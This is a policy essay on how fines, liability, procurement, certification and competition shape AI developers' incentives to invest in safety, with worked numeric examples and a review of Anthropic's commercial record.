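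### Would other penalties work better?

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law and other rules, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and the company's profits from the alleged wrongdoing, according to PPC Land (2026). Taking the profits deters a developer only if it is sure to lose them. If a developer gains $300 million and has a 30% chance of having to hand it over, it loses $90 million on average. The penalty would have to be more than $1 billion, over three times the gain, to deter it. A law could set its maximum fine as a multiple of the gain, although a developer will dispute how much it earned from a single extra month.

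**Higher fines for repeated breaches.** New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine after a first violation. This lets a regulator be lenient about an honest mistake and strict with a company that ignores the warning. But the higher maximum of $3 million is too small to deter the developer in the Heron example, which would have to be caught twice before paying it. Fines that start at 1% of turnover and rise to 3% would still be more lenient for a first breach, but would be large enough to matter to the developer.

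SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A prosecutor can prove a breach by comparing a system card with the company's internal test results, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. This raises *p*, the probability of a penalty, but the maximum fine is unfortunately the same $1 million as for other violations.

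**Personal liability.** The fines in SB 53 and Article 101 fall on the company, so shareholders pay them even though executives choose the release date. An executive might earn a $5 million bonus for beating a rival to market and leave before the company is fined.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies. Fortune (2026) quotes the state's attorney general saying that OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings". In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible for the company's breaches.

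If executives were held responsible for every failure of a model, they might refuse useful releases or have a junior colleague sign the papers. US financial law has a narrower rule that requires chief executives to personally certify their company's financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI law could require a chief executive to certify the safety evidence for each frontier model, and punish only those who knew it was false, such as an executive who hid failed attack tests. Honest executives whose tests missed a danger would not be punished.

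**Exclusion from public contracts.** US agencies can generally bar a dishonest supplier from new contracts for up to three years. If Heron's developer made $400 million a year in profit from such contracts, a three-year ban would cost it $1.2 billion. With a 30% chance of a ban, the expected loss would be $360 million, enough to outweigh the gain from the early release. However, an agency that depends on the model may be unwilling to enforce a ban, and a ban has no effect on a developer without government customers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows why a law should require proof of a breach before a ban.

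Suspending a model from the market can cancel the head start that its developer gained by breaking the rule. Heron's developer gained 30 days. If the chance of a sanction is 30% and each day on the market is worth the same, the suspension would have to last at least 100 days (30 ÷ 0.3). A regulator could calculate this more easily than a fine, because it wouldn't need to know what a day is worth to the company. But customers would also lose the model for 100 days, even though they did nothing wrong.

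Under Article 93, the EU could suspend a model only to make its developer comply or to reduce a serious risk, not to punish the developer for past conduct. The strength of the EU's threat to withdraw a model also depends on the fine for disobeying. If leaving the EU would cost Heron's developer $2 billion, it might stay and risk a $1.5 billion fine.

A daily penalty would make refusal more expensive the longer it lasted. The Digital Services Act allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, which would be about $7 million a day for this developer. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" but doesn't set a rate. Adding a rate would be a small change and would make Article 93 much more useful.

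### Could any fine prevent a catastrophe?

If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, as in the earlier $200 billion example, a further fine of $1.5 billion, or even $50 billion, would not change its behaviour.

Fines can still help if they punish the careless act before it leads to harm. A regulator can fine a solvent developer for skipping an attack test or turning off its monitoring. Here *p* is the chance of catching the breach before a disaster, which depends on inspections and whistleblowers.

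Even an early fine may not deter a company that is about to fail. Suppose a start-up has $100 million left and will close in three months unless it releases its model now. A fine can take at most what the start-up has, which it expects to lose anyway if it waits for the tests, so a larger maximum fine won't change its decision. A regulator would need the power to stop the release, or the law would have to put the directors' own money or freedom at risk.

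## When does it pay a developer to be safer than its rivals?

Fines are meant to make carelessness unprofitable. They matter less if careful developers earn more than careless ones anyway, either because customers pay for safety or because the law rewards it. A developer deciding how careful to be has to consider the cost first.

### What do the rules cost?

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act for a single high-risk AI system range from about €10,000 to more than €500,000. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a company already following standard business procedures would spend no more than about €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that a company would need roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The German AI Association, an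 industry group, estimated €300,000 a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what the company was already doing. The Commission's figure leaves out testing and record-keeping that a well-run company would pay for without any law. A start-up that has never kept such records has to build the whole system. The estimators also had a stake in the result, since the Commission was defending its proposal and the association's members will pay the compliance costs.

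*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats another popular figure, that the Act adds up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues. The 17% is the maximum for a company that does none of the required work already, and it applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI applications. If a company spent 10% of its AI budget on such systems, the Act would add at most 1.7% to the whole budget.

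The missing technical standards make compliance more expensive. The Commission surveyed 44 companies in September 2025, and a fifth of those that answered the question expected their costs to rise by at least 80% without standards. From these answers it assumed an average rise of 34% and calculated that postponing the duties would save companies €68–204 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates behind the reform "overly simplistic and one-sided". That criticism seems fair of this estimate, because it relies on guesses from a small group of companies, nearly half of which had more than 750 employees.

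For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07–1.34% of the total investment in a model under the strictest rules then under consideration, or at most $13.4 million for a $1 billion model. The Future Society was campaigning for strict rules, but it says it chose assumptions that would raise the estimate.

The best-documented American figure is for a Biden-era proposal to make frontier developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* notes that business groups thought this far too low, and that an executive at a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. It also warns that official estimates of paperwork are often far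 too high or far too low.

Even $815,500 is trivial for a frontier developer. Delay costs much more. In the earlier example, a month's head start was worth $300 million to Heron's developer, over 350 times as much. The leading developers also already do some of the required work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of the Code with the published practices of more than a dozen companies. A fair estimate of the Code's cost would therefore count only what it adds to those practices.

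### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

If compliance costs €300,000 a year, that is 3% of sales for a CV-tool maker with annual sales of €10 million, but 0.03% for a rival with €1 billion. The small company may also pay more for the same work. California's economists assumed that a new privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours, which would cost $6,768 at their estimated staff wage of $56.40 an hour. A business with no suitable staff might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would cost $17,760.

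The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows what can happen when such costs fall on a whole market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. When the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of available apps disappeared, and the rate of new launches then fell by 47%. Launches of apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as launches overall, so the missing apps weren't all worthless. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

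Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That figure doesn't include the value of better privacy, and the GDPR applied so widely that the study had few unaffected apps for comparison. Besides raising many developers' costs, the law cut their advertising income, which the AI Act mostly won't do.

The effect on market power did not last as long. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for EU users. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators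 watched most closely.

These studies are a serious warning about high-risk AI systems, many of which come from small companies. A free official test kit for hiring software would help a small developer more than a simplified form, because designing and running the tests probably costs more than the paperwork. The studies are less relevant to frontier models, because the price of chips keeps small companies out even without regulation.

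### Are the leading labs trying to shut out rivals?

When the heads of large AI companies ask for regulation, critics across party lines suspect that they want to burden their competitors. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the labs of wanting to form a cartel.

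The labs' main reply is that the rules exempt small companies. A post on X archived by The Code, written from Anthropic's side, says the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers while helping smaller competitors. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, which is consistent with that claim.

Small developers can lose their exemption over time, though. In October David Sacks objected that a draft bill from Anthropic set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable for any fixed compute threshold. If a training run of that size cost $50 million today and the price halved every two years, it would cost about $6 million in six years. The June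 framework avoided this problem by adding a test of revenue or research spending.

Khan raises a different problem, that audits and tests act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up first reaches the frontier. The fee may be small, since a $4 million audit adds only 0.2% to the costs of a start-up that spends $2 billion on its model. A 45-day review is harder on the start-up than on a large developer, which can keep selling its old model while it waits. A start-up that spends $100 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $150 million in that time. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by reviewing a company's first frontier model ahead of other models.

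We can't determine the labs' motives from their statements, but we can check who pays for a rule. A rule that costs the largest developers most and exempts everyone else is hard to explain as an attempt to protect those developers.

### Which kinds of safety will customers pay for?

A hospital that buys a triage tool wants it to give correct answers and keep patients' records private. If the tool fails, the hospital suffers, so it will pay more for a better one. But it gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the underlying model to design a weapon. Those safeguards may even annoy its staff by blocking an innocent question about a virus.

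*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the first kind of safety. In its example, competing travel agencies use the same developer's chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Because the agencies bear the cost of these mistakes, they will pay the developer for a safer model, or train it further themselves, even if nobody blames the developer. Competition between the agencies generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

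The developer may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over the price and keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the developer $20 million and save ten agencies $3 million each, or $30 million in total. If the developer can charge only half of each agency's saving, it would earn $15 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. With 20 agencies, it would earn $30 million and go ahead. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum never lowers total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

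For those risks the gap between private and public benefit is far larger. In the earlier example, Heron's flaw created an expected loss of $4 billion a year, or 50 cents per person if spread evenly over the world's eight billion people. If Heron has 50 million customers, their combined share is $25 million. Even if they could all bargain together, they would pay the developer at most $25 million a year to remove the flaw. A customer who switches to a safer model alone reduces their own expected loss by less than 50 cents, because attackers can keep using Heron.

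| Safety measure | Who mainly benefits | Will customers pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | The customer | Yes, if they can tell |
| Protection of customers' data | The customer and the people in the data | Yes, especially businesses |
| Protection of the model against theft | The developer and the public | Partly, since it may also protect their data |
| Blocking help with weapons | The public | Hardly |

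Liability can make a developer care about some harms to other people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. The EU's strict new liability rules start on 9 December. These rules should give developers more reason to make their products reliable, but they won't make a developer pay more than its assets are worth, however large the disaster.

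### How can buyers recognise a safer product?

Customers who want safety still have to know which product is safe. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains this problem using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell.

Suppose half the hiring tools on sale are well tested. A well-tested tool is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $80,000 to make and support, while an untested one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will offer no more than the average value, $70,000. At that price the careful developer loses $10,000 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers soon realise that only untested tools remain, and the price falls to $40,000.

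A trustworthy certificate would solve this. If certification cost $5,000, the careful developer could charge up to $100,000 and make $15,000. The certificate has to be hard for a careless developer to get, and the EU's self-certification for hiring software doesn't ensure that. A certificate is also less trustworthy when the developer pays its own auditor.

Certification mainly helps with safety that customers already want. A certificate could accurately show a hospital that a model resists misuse by terrorists, but the hospital would have little reason to pay for that resistance.

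### Can strict rules make companies more innovative?

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules could pay for themselves. A factory forced to cut its waste might discover a cheaper process, and companies in its country might then sell the technology to others. Critics asked why a profit-seeking company would need a regulator to point out an easy way to save money.

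Researchers have since split the idea into a weak version, that rules lead to more innovation, and a strong version, that the innovation more than repays the cost of compliance. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries with higher environmental compliance costs later spent more on research, but they found little evidence of more patents. In a 2013 review, Stefan Ambec and colleagues judged the evidence fairly clear for the weak version and mixed for the strong one. Outside environmental law, the fall in app launches after the GDPR counts against even the weak version, as does the burst of patents after the FDA relaxed its rules on some devices.

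The idea is more plausible for AI where a safety tool is also a product. A developer that has to log what its agents do may find that customers will pay for the logs. Rules that set a result but leave the method open give it more room to find such products. Customers won't pay a developer to block help with weapons, but a cheaper way to block it would still save the developer money.

### Why does rivalry wear down caution?

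*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. The danger can also increase when teams know how far each has got, because a team that knows it is behind may take risks to catch up.

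A simpler example with invented figures shows how two developers can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. They are equally capable and compete for a market that will bring the winner $10 billion in profit. If both are careful or both rush, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance. Each developer that rushes creates a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost both of them $20 billion. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn.

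| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer rushes | $7 billion | About $3 billion |

Each developer expects to earn more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and expect about $3 billion each. If both were careful, each would expect $5 billion. If a rule binds only one developer, that developer can expect $1 billion and its rival $7 billion. A rule that binds both makes each better off, provided the expected penalty for rushing is a little over $2 billion.

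*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, looks for ways to make caution easier to sustain. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperating and gain little by cheating. In the example, if a developer that rushed alone had only a 55% chance of winning, it would expect $4.5 billion, less than the $5 billion from staying careful.

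Real races last for years, so developers can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. The danger grows as the leader gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient companies all make it easier for the two to slow down together. But in one version of the model, racing remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can, so faster safety research may not end the race on its own.

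*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that in this model companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information could increase the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can speed up again if they see a rival cheat. Openness about safety measures is therefore probably more useful than a public ranking of who is ahead.

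There is some evidence that people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were losing chose unsafe development more often. The game was simplified, with no board, regulator or real disaster to fear, so the result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size. Even Karpf, who doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom".

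### How much business would safety have to win?

Suppose a developer is considering a safety programme that would cost $200 million a year. It competes in a market with $10 billion of yearly sales and keeps 40% of each extra dollar of sales as profit. The programme pays for itself if it raises the developer's market share by more than:

$200 million ÷ ($10 billion × 40%) = 5%

Each percentage point of the market brings $100 million in sales and $40 million in profit, so being safer pays only if the developer wins more than five points or keeps that many it would otherwise have lost. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

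| Situation | Market share needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 points |
| Profit margin of 20% | 10 points |
| The programme also delays a release, costing $300 million in profit | 12.5 points |
| The programme also wins $100 million of profit on other contracts | 2.5 points |

The programme's overall return can hide a loss on part of it. Suppose a developer spends $120 million on reliability and data protection, which customers notice, and $80 million on preventing weapons misuse, which they don't. If the programme wins four points, it brings in $160 million and loses $40 million overall. The developer could keep all four points and make a $40 million profit by dropping the misuse work. It could then honestly advertise that safety is good for business, despite having cut the part that matters most to everyone else.

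Rivals may also copy the programme. If they do, nobody gains market share from it, but a developer that dropped it might lose customers, so the market would still support the part that customers value. Commercial evidence is needed to establish how often safer developers have won business.

### What rewards can law and contracts add?

Governments and other institutions can reward safety that ordinary customers ignore. The EU offers a small reward to companies that sign the Code of Practice. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust them more, while developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. He names Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed.

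Less paperwork is worth little to a company that size. A lower fine could matter more, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets fines. If signing reduced a possible $1.5 billion fine by a fifth, and the developer thought it had a 30% chance of being fined, it would expect to save $90 million. Before reducing a fine, the Commission should require evidence that the developer kept its commitments, or companies will sign and do nothing else.

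Public purchasing could be a much larger reward. OpenAI's June blueprint includes a procurement gate, a requirement developers must meet before the government buys their models. If Heron's developer made $400 million a year from public contracts, keeping them would be worth as much as ten points of market share in the break-even example. A government also has good reason to pay for protecting strangers, since they are its citizens. As Khan notes, the gate needs tests and assessors that don't exist yet, so officials could start by requiring proof that a developer protects its models from theft.

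An insurer can also reward precautions by charging safer developers less, as in the earlier example of compulsory insurance. But few developers would buy enough cover for a $200 billion disaster unless the law required it, and some insurers have moved to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

### Can developers simply agree to be careful?

In the race example, both developers would earn more if they promised each other not to rush, but competition law makes such a promise risky. US and EU law both forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a promise to delay new models could look very much like such an agreement.

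Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Rivals can also agree to provide less safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

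Competition law gives developers more freedom to share test methods, warn each other about attacks and adopt a public standard that anyone can exceed. The legal risk grows when they discuss release dates, prices or how fast to train. A narrow exemption could protect safety talks if officials attended them and published a summary, but it wouldn't stop companies from breaking their promises.

A law that makes every developer run the same tests before release avoids the problem. Each company then has to wait until it has run the tests, so it doesn't need to ask its rivals about their plans.

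## What does the record show about safety and commercial success?

In the earlier example, a safety programme had to win a developer more than five points of market share to pay for itself. Nobody has measured how much market share real safety work wins. The usual test case is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and presented their new company as the careful one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the goal of developing AI responsibly.

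Anthropic has long argued that safety attracts customers, and that a careful company that succeeds pushes its rivals to copy it, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In its IPO filing, Anthropic says businesses choose its model, Claude, partly because it is trained to follow written rules about safety and honesty, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

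The timing suggests that the main cause was a new product. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software, as a research preview in February 2025. The company's reputation for caution can't explain a twelvefold rise in a single year, because it already had that reputation in 2023, when few businesses bought from it. Rijo notes that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, which suggests that much of the money comes from programming and from companies that build their own products on Claude. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives another reason for the company's lead, its early focus on business customers.

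An outside rating of Anthropic's safety work also fell while its sales rose. SaferAI, which grades developers on how they manage severe risks, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, according to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The score is weak evidence about buyers, because few of them are likely to have read it. But its decline makes it harder to argue that customers were rewarding better protection against catastrophe.

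Some safety research makes a model easier to sell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method developed partly to keep AI systems in line with human wishes. People who compared the answers preferred those of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is better evidence that the training made the model more appealing than any revenue figure would be, because the raters judged answers to the same requests. However, the comparison concerns usefulness to the customer, and a model that follows instructions well may also follow instructions from criminals.

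The revenue figures don't rule out a modest benefit from safety. If Anthropic's reputation for safety brought in 2% of its third-quarter revenue, that would be $340 million in three months, enough to pay for a large safety programme. An effect of that size would not be noticeable next to the growth from coding.

### What do businesses look for in a supplier?

Surveys could reveal a smaller effect, but the organisations that run them often have a stake in the answer. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, published *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* and a *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. The technology news site VentureBeat runs a monthly survey of buyers, described in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). Marshall also reports figures from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills and so records what its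 customers pay for.

| Data | Who was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2024 | 600 US business technology buyers | Reasons for switching models: security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42% |
| Menlo, mid-2025 | About 150 technical decision-makers | 11% had changed supplier in a year, mostly in search of better performance |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees | Main worry about letting a model developer coordinate their AI agents: inflexibility, 28% |
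| Ramp, August 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | 43.8% paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI |

Menlo's 2024 result is the most favourable to Anthropic's claim, but the survey combined security and safety in one answer. A bank worried about leaked records would have chosen the same answer as a buyer worried about biological weapons, and the first worry is far more common among companies. The top three reasons were also nearly tied, and the investor behind the survey profits if people believe that safety attracts customers.

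VentureBeat's respondents volunteered, and the leading supplier in its survey changed almost every month as the sample changed. Even a random sample of 169 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, too large to reliably detect the five-point effect in the earlier example. Ramp's records show actual payments rather than what people claim to value, but they leave out many large companies and don't show why anybody paid.

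The payments do suggest that customers have little loyalty. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Ramp's customers switch easily between models according to performance, price and restrictions on data. Anthropic's own accounts are consistent with this. Nolan writes that lower prices and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

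### What if customers dislike a safety measure?

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all conversations with Fable and Mythos for 30 days. Stored conversations can help a developer catch misuse, such as the split-up requests in the Heron example. But storing them also keeps a hospital's or bank's confidential information on another company's computers for a month.

In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant whose firm works closely with Anthropic said that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". OpenAI saw an opportunity and publicised its offer not to retain business customers' data. It also previewed a system that would let those customers hold the data themselves.

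In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. He also blames disappointing models and a strong new rival from OpenAI, so it is unclear how much revenue the retention policy cost. The episode is still one of the more informative in Anthropic's record because two kinds of safety, protecting customers' data and detecting misuse, were in conflict. Customers prioritized protecting their own data, and a competitor tried to profit from that preference. Storing the data with the customer might satisfy both needs, if the developer can still detect misuse there.

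### What did refusing the Pentagon cost?

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's later stand on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led to its designation as a supply-chain risk.

The company challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California called the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That ruling keeps restrictions on the use of Claude by the Pentagon and by defence contractors doing Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has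 asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract was worth a little over 1% of a single quarter's revenue. The larger danger is that other customers stay away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts. In court papers in March, Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, though a company suing over its losses has a reason to estimate them generously. Revenue rose by 144% in the following quarter, so the refusal plainly didn't cripple the business, though revenue might have risen faster without the dispute.

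The refusal seems to have helped Claude among the general public. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of the Claude app roughly doubled over the two days when the dispute peaked in late February. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time, and people deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. The dispute very probably caused these changes, because they came so soon after the news. Publicity alone wouldn't explain why so many people deleted ChatGPT, though it may have introduced some people to Claude.

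Most people who download a chatbot never pay for it, so this surge in downloads was worth much less than it appeared. People were also responding to a moral position on weapons and surveillance that anyone could understand from a headline. A better defence against model theft would not have increased downloads.

### Did rivals follow Anthropic's lead?

The second half of Anthropic's argument is that rivals copy good practice. In September 2023 it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul each promised to write one.

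The order of events fits the claim, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic caused what followed. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably made this easier by providing a model to copy, while governments gave companies a reason to copy it. Publishing a framework also takes little effort, so the harder test is whether companies do what they promised.

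*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, checked the public record of 16 companies against eight promises they made in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of them scored zero.

The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. The true figure for weight protection is therefore probably higher than 17%. Still, the public can't rely on a promise without a way to check whether the company kept it. Companies can also miss the deadlines in their voluntary promises. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a finished version within three months and delivered it in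 August.

Anthropic withdrew its most expensive safety promise. Its original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company replaced it with safety goals that it calls ambitious but non-binding, and promised regular risk reports, reviewed by outside experts in some cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

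The explanation is reasonable, as the race example showed, but it is also an admission that after more than two years, the race to the top had not extended to the most costly measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. No evidence shows that investors demanded the change, though they clearly didn't punish it.

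Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, so it was not retreating from costly principles in general. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would accept evaluators inside its offices but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. By early December it had gone slightly further, with its 14-day wait and its postponement of training for the next generation of models, though both steps are far smaller than an open-ended pause.

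### What does unsafe conduct cost a company?

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is the clearest example of a company that got into trouble over harm to its users. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued it, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of its former billion-dollar valuation.

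The lawsuits were surely expensive for Character.AI, and its ban on teenagers drove away many of its keenest users. But it also had to compete against much larger companies without its founders. Google had hired them in August 2024 and paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology, and much of that money went to shareholders. Some of the people who had built and financed the service were therefore paid before the first of these lawsuits, which seriously weakens bankruptcy as a deterrent.

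Share prices offer a way to measure the damage to larger companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 8% of its market value, or $100 billion, in one day in February 2023 after its Bard chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement. A year later its shares fell by more than 4% after its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. In both cases investors may have worried less about the error than about whether Google was falling behind its competitors in AI. The 2023 fall came the day after Microsoft presented a rival product, and the shares had recovered by April.

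Studies of many companies give a better estimate than single cases. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), by Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang, found that share prices fell by about 0.6% around the announcement of a data breach, and that the effect soon faded. For a company worth $500 billion, that is a loss of $3 billion, which would justify considerable spending on data security if it lasted. A temporary fall matters much less to a company that isn't about to sell shares.

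OpenAI's business customers don't appear to have left because of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Of the businesses that use Ramp, 39% paid OpenAI in May and 39.8% in August. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, spending on OpenAI overtook spending on Anthropic in the week of 7 September for the first time since February 2024, according to Marshall.

OpenAI had a strong new model at the time, so it might have gained even more without the breach. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations that summer, so neither of the two leading companies was an obviously safer choice for customers. Forlini reports that the incidents made businesses more afraid of losing control of their data, but this was mainly a concern for themselves rather than for other organisations that might be harmed as Hugging Face was.

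### Will people pay more for safer AI?

Experiments can isolate the effect of safety by offering otherwise similar products. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and found that a label from an independent auditor significantly increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis. This suggests a market for certified hiring and hospital tools, but the participants didn't have to pay for the label.

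Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in cost, transparency and energy use. The title of their 2022 article states the result: *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*. An explanation helps the person who buys the assistant, whereas lower energy use mainly helps other people. The experiment didn't test whether people would pay for protection against weapons or loss of control, but it supports the prediction that customers will pay little for benefits that go to strangers.

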